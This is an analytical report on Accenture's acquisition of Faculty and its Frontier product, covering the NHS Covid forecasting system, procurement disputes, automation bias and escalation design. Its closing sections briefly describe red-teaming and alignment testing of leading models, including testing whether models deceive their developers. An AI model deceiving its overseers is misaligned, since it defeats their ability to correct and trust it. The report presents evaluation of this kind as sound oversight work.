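OpenAI, one of these partners, has an unrelated product also called Frontier. It introduced this platform in early 2026 for building, running and managing AI agents, which it calls "AI coworkers". Faculty had been using the name since May 2022.

On 23 February, three weeks before Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty, OpenAI announced multi-year partnerships with Accenture, Capgemini, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group to help companies adopt its platform. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), Accenture will advise clients on strategy, connect the platform to their systems and data, and help run it over the long term. Each of the four firms is setting up a dedicated practice whose staff OpenAI will certify. TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies* reports that OpenAI's sales chief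 said the company went to consultancies because they already had close relationships with the businesses it wanted to reach.

Accenture is therefore a "Frontier Alliance partner" for OpenAI's Frontier and the owner of Faculty's Frontier, so a job advertisement or press release that mentions "Accenture" and "Frontier" could refer to either. References to AI coworkers or the Frontier Alliances point to OpenAI's product, while decision intelligence and computational twins point to Faculty's.

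The products do different jobs. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that handles a customer's complaint by looking up the customer's records, checking company policy, filing an update, and referring the case to a person only if necessary. Faculty's Frontier would be more useful for deciding what the policy should be, for example by simulating how a more generous refund rule would affect costs and staffing.

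The two products could also work together. An agent on OpenAI's platform might detect low stock, use a Frontier twin to calculate how much to order, and place the order once a planner approves it. Neither OpenAI's alliance announcement nor Accenture's announcement of the completed purchase describes such a connection. The products overlap most in the part that staff talk to. ADA answers a planner's questions and watches for problems, but an agent on OpenAI's platform could do this too. If clients settle on one agent for all their work, Frontier may become a tool that other companies' agents use for calculations. ADA would then be less important, but the twin could still be valuable.

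The alliance may also strain Accenture's relations with other suppliers. Fortune's *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini* (2026) pointed out that customers might choose OpenAI's platform over traditional business software, which could cause tension between software companies and the consultancies. OpenAI's platform could also partly replace Faculty Frontier, and Accenture is helping to sell both.

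### Are clients stuck at pilots?

The business case for the purchase has three premises: clients have tried AI but rarely get past pilots, the difficulty of connecting AI models to real decisions is what stops them, and a product for making that connection, installed by a large consulting workforce, can solve the problem.

The first premise has considerable support, though much of it comes from people who sell a solution. Brookes used the premise to launch Frontier 3 in 2025. In a sponsored interview with Nikkei Business Special, Hoshina, who leads AI work at Accenture in Japan, said that 42% of Japanese firms had reached the trial stage with AI, a high share by world standards, but only 24% had moved on to full use. It isn't clear from the interview whether the 24% is a share of all firms or of those that ran trials. If it is a share of all firms, more than half of those that tried AI went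 on to use it fully, so most did not get stuck at the trial stage.

Warner made the point more strongly in October, seven months after the purchase. At an online event that Accenture sponsored, he said the number of large business or government processes truly rebuilt with AI at their core was "basically close to zero" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Close to zero'*). In his view, most companies had used AI for peripheral tasks such as marketing and taking meeting notes. He compared them to early factories that used electricity only for lighting, before owners redesigned production around electric motors.

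This supports the claim that a large market remains. It is also awkward for the head of Faculty to say, since the company has sold applied AI since 2014 and Frontier since 2022. If almost no core process anywhere has been rebuilt around AI, very few of Faculty's own clients can have done it. But Warner set a high bar for what counts as rebuilding a process. A drug company could save months by choosing its trial sites with Frontier and still run its trials in much the same way as before.

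### Is the obstacle technical or political?

Suppliers tend to identify the obstacle that their own product removes. Faculty says companies lack a link between their models and their decisions, and it sells a product to provide that link. OpenAI said in February that the limit was how organisations build and run agents, and it sells a platform for doing so. eWeek mentioned complicated data, governance, and worries about trust and risk. A company can have all of these problems at once, so a client has to find out which one is holding it back before it buys anything.

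At the October event, Warner called AI transformations "politics projects", and said that until recently he had thought of them as technology projects. He still thinks building the AI is a technology project, but that the difficulty is getting a large organisation to change around it. An executive from the insurer AXA agreed, and said the work was increasingly about winning people's support.

Greg Ulrich of Mastercard said that if a company speeds up one step of an 80-step process, the next step develops a backlog. He thought the difficult part was rethinking the process, not automating a piece of it with an agent. Suppose inspectors in a warehouse pass 200 orders a week and packers can handle 220. An AI tool that doubles the inspectors' output to 400 will raise dispatches only to 220, while the packing queue grows by 180 orders a week. A tool like Frontier could help by simulating the process,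 which would show the backlog before the firm paid for the AI tool and might lead it to hire a packer instead.

But a simulation can't settle who should bear the losses from a decision. If Frontier recommended moving a product from one factory to another to save £2 million a year, the manager of the first factory might lose staff, budget and a bonus, and so would have good reason to question the model. A twin contains hundreds of assumptions, and some are certain to be wrong. Using the same twin for every department would at least stop them arguing from different forecasts, though they might then argue more about its assumptions.

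Warner's account therefore weakens the second premise. The kind of change he wants requires connecting models to decisions, but if the politics are harder, a company that installs Frontier perfectly may still fail to make that change.

### Can a product and a large workforce fix it?

Accenture looks better suited than Faculty was to the political problem of winning executives' support. Ulrich said that Mastercard relies on its chief executive's backing, including weekly updates with the chief executive's direct reports. Accenture already works for the heads of many large companies, so it may be able to get such backing, which a 400-person software company would find difficult. It also has staff in regions where Gartner found that Faculty had little presence.

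Warner's view is convenient for Accenture too, because if AI projects fail for political reasons, clients need the consulting it sells as well as software. He could still be right. He was admitting that his earlier view had been mistaken, and executives from two of Accenture's potential clients said similar things. But none of the four speakers gave evidence that outside consultants solve the problem, and Ulrich said that nobody had solved the politics of large organisations.

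The earlier partnership is the closest thing to a test of the third premise. Accenture had been Frontier's preferred implementation partner for two years when Gartner found, in January 2026, that few of Faculty's own customers had adopted the product, so access to a large consultancy had not been enough by itself to make it popular. This was not a fair test, because Accenture had less reason to promote Frontier before owning it, and Frontier 3 was only three months old.

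Accenture also has to teach its staff to use Frontier. Faculty brought about 400 people to a company of more than 800,000. OpenAI said in February that Accenture was giving tens of thousands of its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of ChatGPT, and had more people trained through OpenAI's certification programme than any other company. Accenture gave no training figure for Frontier when it completed its purchase of Faculty. Learning to work with a twin is also much harder than learning to use a chatbot, because someone has to build and check the twin for each client.

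The Decision Space, one of Frontier's best features, could make the politics worse because it records who decided what, why, and whether the savings appeared. Managers who accept a recommendation that fails will have that on record, so they may prefer to keep planning in a private spreadsheet. Warner advised companies not to worry much about "the blame game" for now, except after critical incidents such as a major security breach, and to give people credit for trying things that may fail. Clients who follow this advice will probably get more honest records from Frontier and so be better able to judge whether it works.

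## The NHS Early Warning System and mission-critical use

A system is mission-critical if its failure would stop an organisation from doing its essential work, and safety-critical if its failure could injure or kill people. An online shop's payment system is mission-critical because the shop cannot sell anything without it, but nobody gets hurt if it breaks down. A car's airbag is safety-critical because the driver may die if it fails in a crash, though the company that owns the car can carry on working. Air traffic control radar is both, since losing it would halt most flights and could lead to a collision.

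When Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026, it used the term "mission-critical" to describe the company's record, citing the Early Warning System that Faculty built for the NHS during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March, Accenture gave the same example but called Faculty's systems "innovative" instead. Warner said in a January release from Faculty that the company had designed Frontier for "complex, high-stakes environments". Whether these statements show that Frontier has proved itself in a national emergency depends on how well the Early Warning System worked and how much of it Frontier shares.

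### Forecasts for 137 hospital trusts

The Early Warning System forecast up to three weeks ahead how many Covid patients each NHS trust in England would admit and what beds they would need. A trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals. The system covered 137 trusts in seven regions, according to *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), a case study that Faculty wrote for the technology trade association techUK. The system updated its forecasts daily, and staff could also view them for a region or the whole country.

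The Early Warning System combined data on recent hospital admissions, positive Covid tests, calls to the NHS's 111 advice line, and people's movements, which came from Apple and Google. Tests and calls are useful because many people get tested or ask for advice days before they are ill enough to go to hospital. Faculty's *Lesson 02 NHS*, a chapter of its book about its customers, also lists virus samples from sewage. These probably contributed little. In a witness statement to the public inquiry into the pandemic, Warner (2023) said that Faculty's sewage models were for research only, and that the sewage programme paused soon after Faculty validated the model that fed the Early Warning System.

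The statistical method was Bayesian hierarchical modelling, which uses data from similar places to improve estimates for places with little data. Suppose, with invented figures, that admissions at a small trust seem to be growing by 40% a week, but the trust admits so few patients that this estimate has a typical error of 30 percentage points. Admissions at nearby trusts are growing by 10% a week on average, and individual trusts typically differ from that average by 15 points. The model weights each growth rate by one divided by the square of its typical error, so the trust's own data get a fifth of the weight and the estimate becomes 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16% a week. If the trust now admits five patients a day, the model predicts about eight a day in three weeks, compared with 14 from the trust's data alone.

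For a large trust whose own estimate has an error of only five points, the same calculation gives the trust's data nine tenths of the weight and predicts growth of 37%. This is a sensible way to treat noisy data, but it makes the model's predictions slower to reflect a real, sudden outbreak at a small trust.

### Who used the forecasts

About 1,000 NHS staff used the system, including analysts at individual trusts and the members of Gold Command, the committee that ran the NHS's national response. Gold Command met every day at 5.30pm. According to Faculty, the committee had to decide where to send oxygen, ventilators and protective equipment, whether to move patients to quieter hospitals, and whether to cancel planned operations to free beds. When London ran out of intensive care beds in January 2021, the forecasts helped leaders choose hospitals that would still have room weeks later, and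 helicopters took critically ill patients there.

People made these decisions. Ming Tang, the chief data and analytics officer of NHS England, said the emergency team and the data scientists met every day to compare the forecasts with their own experience. Keith Willett, who led the national response, said the system let his team review the problems they would probably face over the next one to two weeks. Their accounts are valuable because both worked for the customer, but they gave them for Faculty's own publications.

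At one point, the Early Warning System and other models predicted a jump in cases in a Midlands city, and officials thought they would need a local lockdown. Faculty's data scientists looked at what was driving the forecast and found that the extra cases all came from one hospital, with no sign of wider spread. They suggested that the NHS first investigate whether patients were catching the virus in the hospital, which, according to Faculty, was the cause.

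The forecast rise in cases was the same whichever explanation was true, but each explanation called for a completely different response. The system could show how much each input had contributed to a forecast, which gave the analysts a lead, but they still had to work out what was causing the infections.

In his evidence to the inquiry, Warner called the forecasts "one of many key pieces of information" that the NHS's incident directors used. This is a more modest description than the one in Faculty's book, which calls the system the "analytical centrepiece" of the decision-making process. The NHS also had other forecasts. *EpiBeds* (Overton, Pellis and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that gave the NHS weekly predictions of admissions and occupied beds for each UK nation.

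"Mission-critical" overstates the system's importance if it means the NHS could not have worked without it. Hospitals treated Covid patients in the first wave, before Faculty had fully developed the system, and would have continued to do so if it had failed, though with less warning. But a mistake could have affected patients' safety. For example, a hospital could have run short of ventilators if a forecast was much too low and nobody questioned it.

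### One published figure for accuracy

Faculty has published one comparison of the system's accuracy. Faculty's *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic* says the system was 112% better at predicting admissions than "a simpler model", but does not identify that model, the measure of accuracy or the test period.

The 112% figure might mean that the simpler model's errors were 2.12 times as large as the Early Warning System's, in which case the system cut errors by 53%. It cannot mean that errors fell by 112%, because a perfect forecast would reduce them by only 100%. A 53% cut would be impressive if the simpler model was already good, but less so if that model just assumed that admissions would stay at today's level. If a hospital's admissions then doubled from 20 to 40 a day, the simpler model would be wrong by 20. The Early Warning System would be wrong by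 about nine, so it might have predicted 31 admissions instead of 40.

Neither Faculty's case studies nor Warner's evidence to the inquiry gives an error rate or the share of results that fell inside the forecast ranges. NHS staff, however, could see past forecasts beside actual outcomes on their dashboard, along with the reliability of the confidence intervals. Faculty says the aim was to help users trust the system neither too much nor too little, which is the right aim for such a display. Since the dashboard showed these comparisons, the records needed for a proper public evaluation probably existed.

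Faculty also gives different totals of predictions. Its case study says the system made over half a million, while Warner told the inquiry that it made "millions of accurate individual predictions". Both totals could be right, though neither is evidence of accuracy. The techUK case study mentions 500 forecasts a day, which adds up to half a million in 1,000 days. If each forecast contained a separate figure for each of the next 21 days, there would be about ten million individual predictions.

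Warner also argues for the system's quality by pointing out that Faculty's model kept running when SPI-M, the group of scientists that modelled the pandemic for the government, stopped issuing forecasts. According to Faculty's book, SPI-M stopped because the uncertainties had become too large. Faculty's model may have coped better because it looked only three weeks ahead and used detailed hospital data. But SPI-M may also have been right to stop. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing Faculty's forecasts for that period with the admissions that followed.

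The system won a Health Service Journal award in March 2022. The journal's deputy editor said the judges chose the winners primarily for innovativeness and commitment to healthcare, so the award does not measure accuracy either.

### From a good forecast to a good allocation

Even with very accurate forecasts, the NHS could have sent its equipment to the wrong places. An error in a forecast can also leave the allocation unchanged. Suppose two hospitals will need 30 and 10 extra ventilators next week, and the NHS has 20 to send. A forecast of 45 and 15 is 50% too high for both hospitals. But if officials divide the 20 ventilators in proportion to the forecast, they will send 15 to the first hospital and five to the second, as they would with a perfect forecast.

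Even if the forecast is perfect, the first hospital may have only enough trained staff to run eight more ventilators. If officials send it 15, seven will sit unused while the second hospital is five short. A good allocation depends on staffing, transport and how officials weigh patients' competing needs, as well as on the forecast. Faculty does not describe the Early Warning System as having an optimiser that took these other factors into account. The NHS combined the forecasts with local knowledge and other data, so the people who did this deserve part of the credit for any good allocation.

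In its case study for techUK, Faculty says the system helped direct ventilators and oxygen to where they were needed "so no hospital has run out". When it announced the award, Faculty (2022) quoted Kirby, then its director of healthcare, as saying the system had saved "thousands of lives". Neither claim is supported by a comparison with outcomes without the system. Lockdowns, vaccines and cancelled operations also reduced the pressure on hospitals, so the lack of ventilator shortages does not show how much the forecasts helped.

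National results are no better as a guide to how useful the forecasts were. Heather Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, concluded in March 2026 that the health service had only just survived (Pym, *An overwhelmed NHS only just survived the pandemic*). She cited evidence that parts of it had been overwhelmed. This is weak evidence against the forecasts, because hospitals could be warned of a surge and still lack the nurses or beds to handle it.

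Gold Command could have tested the system's value with little effort by writing down its plan on some days before seeing the forecasts and again afterwards. Analysts could later have worked out which plan would have left fewer hospitals short of equipment. Frontier's Decision Space, which records expected and actual outcomes, would make this test easier today.

### What Frontier shares with the Early Warning System

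There is no public evidence that Frontier contains code from the Early Warning System. In April 2021, Faculty said it would deliver the system, and new forecasting tools for the NHS, through the Faculty Platform, an environment in which data scientists build and run models (Faculty, 2021). It did not mention Frontier, which was already in development. At Frontier's launch in May 2022, Warner wrote for Faculty that the company had put "the very best of our experience" into the product, and listed its Covid work among earlier projects. Faculty also named the NHS as an existing user at the launch, so some NHS work may have moved to Frontier by then. But Faculty does not mention such a move in its accounts of the Early Warning System.

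The methods only partly overlap. Faculty describes the Early Warning System as a statistical forecast, while Frontier simulates a process and recommends an action. A Bayesian hierarchical model could supply a computational twin with the number of patients arriving each day, but even perfect arrival forecasts would not be evidence that the twin correctly predicted how long patients would queue or the effect of opening another ward.

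Faculty did work on a simulator during the pandemic. Oxford University researchers built OpenABM, which simulated the spread of the virus between individual people, and Faculty helped write the interface that let others adjust it to their own outbreaks. Warner told the inquiry that Faculty also recruited data scientists from Goldman Sachs to add a model of the economy, so that ministers could weigh the harm from a lockdown against that from the virus. This work was much closer in purpose to Frontier than the Early Warning System was. Warner does not believe the government used the economic model widely.

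The products' design ideas have more in common. Both let users compare old forecasts with results, and Faculty built both around particular decisions instead of general dashboards. The same people were also involved, as Warner, Brookes and Kirby all worked on the pandemic response.

The Early Warning System is therefore better evidence of what Faculty's staff can do than of what Frontier can do. Even as evidence about the staff, it reflects a level of attention that a company buying Frontier from Accenture for its warehouses should not expect. Faculty assigned its chief executive, chief technology officer, director of AI and director of health to the pandemic response full-time. Warner said it had never before assigned anyone in those jobs to a single project full-time. The team eventually grew to about 20 people, almost a fifth of the company, and worked in the same building as the NHS's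 leaders.

A newer project that uses Frontier itself would be more relevant evidence. *Frontier at the Frontline* (Harris, 2025) describes Decision IQ for Throughput, which Faculty developed with TeleTracking, an American company that makes software for running hospitals. A computational twin of the hospital forecasts bottlenecks, simulates ways to relieve them and recommends which action to take first. An academic medical centre in the United States was the first to adopt the product. Harris, who works on Frontier at Faculty, reported no results in November 2025, when the hospital's staff were still learning to use it.

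Faculty had proposed something similar for the NHS three years earlier, in *How our Computational Twin architecture could improve patient flow* (2022). In the article, a bed manager tests the effect of doing more planned surgery before trying it on a real ward. Faculty rightly said that such a test has no effect on patient care, but there is a risk when the manager acts on the result. If the twin underestimates how many emergency patients will arrive, the hospital may fill its beds with surgical patients and leave emergency patients waiting on trolleys. Faculty acknowledged in the article that problems with the flow of care may harm patients.

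Warner told the inquiry in 2023 that Faculty would no longer work on the Early Warning System with NHS England, and regretted that the NHS had not extended it to flu and future pandemics. In November 2023, a consortium led by Palantir won a £330 million contract for the NHS's new national data platform, according to NHS England. The consortium included Accenture, which bought Faculty more than two years later.

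### The pandemic contracts and patient data

Critics of Faculty's pandemic work mostly questioned how it had won its contracts and what it could do with NHS data. Faculty did the NHS work under a contract to help set up an AI laboratory for NHSX, then the health service's digital unit. According to Warner, Faculty won this contract in open competition in January 2020 and signed it on 13 February. When the pandemic began, Faculty and NHSX added the Covid work to the contract because of the urgency, so no other company had a chance to bid for the Covid work.

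The government released the contract in 2020, hours before the news site openDemocracy was due to sue for its release. The contract was worth more than £1 million, according to openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech*. The original terms gave Faculty and other companies intellectual property rights and allowed them to train their models on NHS data and profit from the results. Government lawyers said a later amendment had fixed this problem in Faculty's contract, but they did not release the amendment at the time.

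The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) reported a related worry that the companies would come out of the crisis with a commercial advantage. NHSX replied that their access was temporary, limited to specific purposes and subject to data protection rules. Faculty (2020) added that it did not collect or sell data, that the NHS kept control of everything, and that it would return or destroy the data after the emergency.

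Faculty also overstated the privacy of the NHS's Covid data store when it said that all the information in it was "anonymous". Later in the same statement, it said that some of the data the NHS used was only pseudonymised, which means that names and other identifiers are replaced with codes. NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store* lists Faculty among the organisations with access to pseudonymised data, and classes such data as personal. Pseudonymised data is not anonymous because someone with the key to the codes, or with enough other information about a patient, may be able to work out whose record it is.

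The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, included three Faculty contracts in a sample of 20 from the start of the pandemic. According to its report *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the public bodies had not documented any consideration of possible conflicts of interest in two cases, and had not documented why they chose Faculty in one. The three contracts, from NHSX, the housing ministry and the business department, were worth £2.9 million in total, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Government must get a grip on conflicts of interest in public procurement*.

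The missing paperwork mattered because Faculty had two connections to the government. Lord Agnew, a Cabinet Office minister, owned shares in the company. Warner's brother Ben worked in Downing Street with Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, who had run the Vote Leave campaign. Warner told the inquiry that he had disclosed the family relationship informally when he started and formally on 1 April 2020. Faculty's lawyers denied that Cummings had given the company preferential treatment, according to The Week's *Vote Leave's AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m*.

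The National Audit Office did not find that anyone had broken the rules to help Faculty. Its *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) examined 20 contracts that it had chosen because they looked risky, so they are not representative of government procurement. In the cases with possible conflicts involving ministers, it found that the ministers had declared their interests, and it found no evidence that they had taken part in the decisions. But without records, a public body cannot easily prove that it chose a supplier fairly, even if it did.

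Accounts of the housing ministry's £400,000 contract also conflict. Privacy International's *Faculty wins £400,000 UK government contract to analyse social media data* says the ministry asked no other firm to bid. Paul writes in *UK Gov Contract Awarded to Vote Leave AI Firm, Faculty* that the ministry had held a competitive round in which nobody else took part.

### Other high-stakes work

Faculty won 20 public contracts worth £11.2 million between 2018 and July 2021, according to The Citizens' *Revealed* (2021). Byline Times (2021) reported that its biggest customers were the health department (£3.8 million) and the Home Office (just over £3 million). Faculty won these contracts before Frontier went on sale.

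Warner's evidence to the inquiry, the January 2026 release from Faculty and Harris's article give examples of high-stakes work, but only the project with TeleTracking clearly uses Frontier:

| Field | Faculty's work | Frontier or a custom system? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Detecting Islamic State propaganda videos for the Home Office | Custom, built before Frontier's launch |
| Security | "Helping governments prevent terror attacks" | Not stated |
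| Defence | No example given | Not applicable |
| Energy | Bringing new sources of renewable energy online | Not stated |
| Public services | Advising the environment department on machine learning for policing fisheries | Advice, with no product named |
| Public services | Opening up education records while protecting students' identities | No product named |
| Health | Forecasting emergency admissions for the NHS | Planned for the Faculty Platform |
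| Health | Managing the flow of patients with TeleTracking | Frontier |

This work can be very different from decision intelligence. The propaganda detector, for example, examines a video and blocks the upload if it detects propaganda. It doesn't need an optimiser or a twin of a business process, so even an excellent detector would be weak evidence that Frontier can plan a supply chain.

The emergency admissions tool is closer to Frontier's purpose. Faculty compared it to the Early Warning System and said the tool would help hospital managers plan staff and beds. However, in 2023 Warner listed it among the tools the NHS had failed to build on.

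Whether Faculty's energy work is mission-critical depends on details missing from its release. Choosing which wind farm to connect first is a planning problem that would suit Frontier well, and a mistake would mostly waste time and money. Balancing a power grid's supply and demand is both mission-critical and safety-critical, because a blackout can stop a hospital's equipment within seconds. An energy company considering Frontier should ask which of these Faculty has done, and with what software.

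## What safety means for a system that recommends decisions

People who discuss Faculty use "AI safety" to mean three kinds of work. The first is making clients' systems reliable and fair, so that a hospital's bed forecast is accurate and works as well in a poor district as in a rich one. The second is keeping people in control, so that a bed manager can question the forecast and refuse to act on it. The third is testing leading AI models for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving their developers or helping someone make a biological weapon.

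A system that is safe in one respect can be unsafe in another. Fair and accurate forecasts can still cause harm if nobody can stop the system from acting on the rare ones that are wrong. A language model that refuses every request about weapons can still advise a hospital to close the wrong ward.

### Bias, privacy, explanation and monitoring

Faculty was publishing research on bias before Frontier went on sale. In the 2020 paper *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley and colleagues at Faculty warned that the usual tools for explaining a model do not reliably show whether it is fair. They proposed a method that divides a model's overall unfairness among its inputs. The method works even if the model is not given a person's race or sex, which matters because a postcode can reveal much the same information.

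In Frontier, bias could also come from the goal, even when no model's predictions are biased. Suppose a drug company must choose ten trial sites from 20. Ten of the sites recruit eight patients a year each, 5% of them Black, and the other ten recruit six a year each, 30% of them Black. An optimiser that maximises recruitment will choose the ten faster sites and get 80 patients a year, four of them Black. Five sites of each kind would recruit 70 patients, 11 of them Black. The company has to decide whether a more representative trial is worth recruiting ten fewer patients a year, and then build that decision into the goal or the constraints.

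Faculty says that ADA, Frontier's AI agent, sets out its workings and reasoning clearly. The simulation may show a planner a cause that anyone can inspect, such as a queue at packing. A language model can also explain its proposal in writing, but a fluent explanation may leave out what determined the answer. The planner can test the written explanation by changing the factor that ADA cites. If ADA recommends more stock "because of supplier delays" and still recommends the same amount when the planner sets the delays to zero, the explanation is wrong.

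Faculty's researchers have also found faults in explanations that are more mathematical. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, by Frye and colleagues in 2021, examined a popular method that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. The usual version tests the model on impossible combinations of inputs, such as a six-year-old with 20 years of work experience. The paper showed that these tests can hide a model's reliance on sensitive information, and offered two ways to avoid this. It is good evidence that Faculty's researchers understood the problem, but it doesn't establish that Frontier's explanations avoid it.

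Privacy is easier for a customer to control because Frontier can run inside the customer's own cloud account. However, the Decision Space's record of who accepted which recommendation is also sensitive, so a firm should decide who may see it before collecting the data.

The monitoring that Faculty advertises for ADA mostly covers the business. Somebody also has to monitor ADA itself, by counting how often it breaks a constraint, how often its forecasts miss, and how often staff accept its proposals unchanged.

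| | What a customer could check | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Whether errors and recommendations differ between groups of people | Faculty's published methods |
| Privacy | Which data leave the customer's cloud account | Terms in published government contracts |
| Explanation | Whether changing a cited cause changes the advice | Little beyond a demonstration |
| Monitoring | How often recommendations were wrong, and who noticed | Almost nothing |

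A customer can therefore check most of what matters if its contract gives it access to the models and records. The public has to rely on Faculty's own statements or on what customers choose to publish.

### Do people catch wrong recommendations?

In most of Faculty's accounts of Frontier, a person makes the final decision. This works as a safeguard only if the person notices when the recommendation is wrong, and experiments suggest that people often do not. The tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily is called automation bias.

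Qazi and colleagues tested how errors in a language model's advice affect doctors' diagnoses in a randomised trial in Pakistan, published in 2025 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from the model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those who received only correct advice. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI that covered checking its output, and they were free to ignore the advice.

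The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show how the doctors would have done alone. A larger American experiment included that comparison. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points if it also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without these explanations and 9.1 points with them, but the difference between the two losses could be due to chance.

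Some of those explanations highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias, but most clinicians did not notice it. This is a reason to doubt that ADA's explanations will expose its mistakes.

The design of an approval screen can make human review less reliable. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. When participants had to supply a correction for every error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it. If a planner can accept ADA's proposal with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the firm should expect planners to accept too many proposals.

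None of these experiments tested ADA, and two concern medicine. The classroom stock game run by Baek and colleagues had the opposite result, with the combined score rising when a person made the final decision. People seem to add most when they have information the system lacks, such as news that a competitor has just closed, and much less when they only review a finished answer.

A planner who reviews recommendations can also reject more good ones than bad ones. Suppose ADA makes 1,000 recommendations a month and 50 are wrong. If the planner catches 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the good ones, the planner stops 20 errors, lets 30 through, and rejects about 48 good recommendations. Seven in ten of the planner's rejections are mistakes. A manager who sees these figures may tell the planner to trust the system more, and more errors will then get through.

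### Confidence levels and escalation

ADA attaches a confidence level to its proposals and, according to Faculty, "knows when to escalate" a matter to a person. Both features help with errors that the system can detect. If a product's forecast rests on three weeks of data, the range of outcomes will be wide, and a planner can spend time on that product instead of one with ten years of steady sales.

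They help much less when the model is wrong without any sign of it. One example is the twin that missed the bad batches because it simulated each order's inspection independently. If the firm has promised 160 good orders next week, this twin will put the chance of meeting the promise at 99.8%, when the true chance is about 90%. If the firm has told its agent to refer anything below 95% to a manager, the agent should refer such a promise every week, but it never will because it relies on the twin's figure.

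Escalation should therefore also depend on facts outside the model's own estimate of its accuracy. A firm could refer to a person every decision that exceeds a certain cost or would be hard to reverse, and every case where the inputs lie outside the range of past data or the twin's prediction differs greatly from a simple forecast. These rules would send people some cases that don't need review, which is acceptable where errors are dangerous.

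A firm can also measure how often its own staff catch bad recommendations. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by projecting pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage. A company using Frontier could plant 50 recommendations it knows are wrong, and stop any that staff approve from taking effect. If staff catch 20, the catch rate is about 40%, with a plausible range of 26% to 54%. The estimate is rough, but the company would learn far more about human oversight from it than from a policy stating that a person approves every decision.

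### Who is accountable when an agent errs

At the Accenture-sponsored Fortune event in October 2026, an audience member asked who is responsible when an AI agent goes wrong. Lichtenberg reported that Warner did not think there was one simple answer, but that he would usually hold the business owner responsible for the value an agent delivers, the technologist for whether it works, and the head of information security for keeping it secure.

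This is a sensible way to divide the work of running an agent, but it is less helpful after a mistake. The shop's optimiser, for example, recommended 1,084 units because the data did not yet show that a competitor had closed. The software worked correctly and nobody broke into it, so under Warner's division the business owner is responsible for the loss, even though they may never have seen the demand estimate that caused it. For the division to work, a firm would have to make someone accountable for the assumptions and give that person the time and power to change them.

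Warner's three roles are also all inside the company that uses the agent, but a supplier that configured the twin badly may share the blame, and how much it pays will depend on the contract. People outside the company may suffer most of the harm. If an emergency patient waits all night on a trolley because of a twin's bad advice, the harm to the patient is the same whether the failure was one of value or of functionality.

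Marjorie Janiewicz of the French AI company Mistral, who was on the same panel, thought a better question was whether a company controls the technology it adopts and can set its own limits on it. This question applies well to ADA, because a customer that can't set the agent's permissions can hardly accept responsibility for what the agent does. It also suits Mistral's business, since Mistral sells models that customers can run themselves.

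### Faculty's work on leading AI models

Faculty does not build large language models, but it has helped clients use OpenAI's and says it has also done safety work for OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, is another customer. In January 2025, the Guardian reported that the institute had hired Faculty to survey how people use language models for crime and other harmful purposes.

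The largest such agreement came six months after Accenture bought Faculty. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models, in a partnership led by Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work includes red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Faculty will also test the models' safeguards and assess whether the models behave as their developers intend, known as alignment.

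Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. An ordinary outside evaluator usually gets a finished or nearly finished model and a few weeks to test it. Embedded evaluators are meant to have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to the staff who make those decisions. This lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which nobody can learn by questioning a model.

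Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) described the sums as commitments, but Anthropic said only that each company "expects" to invest them. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the news.

### Can Accenture be independent of Anthropic?

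Accenture's other business with Anthropic is the main reason for doubt. The two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). An evaluation that delayed a new Claude model could therefore leave Accenture's consultants with less work.

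On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. They ask that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the AI companies they examine (AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, 2026). The letter does not name Accenture, but it is hard to see how Accenture could meet that condition. Accenture does meet another condition, that no leading AI company should own or govern the evaluator.

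A second difficulty is that Anthropic is funding the work directly. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, and its defence is that neither exists yet. That is a fair reason to begin with imperfect funding, since the alternative for now may be no embedded evaluation at all. But the arrangement is still not independent, and this defence will get weaker each year that Anthropic keeps paying.

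A month later, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture depends little on Anthropic financially. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. A small charity that got half its income from one AI company would be in a much weaker position to publish bad news. But a large firm can still want to please a partner, and the 7% jump in the share price suggests that investors valued this relationship highly.

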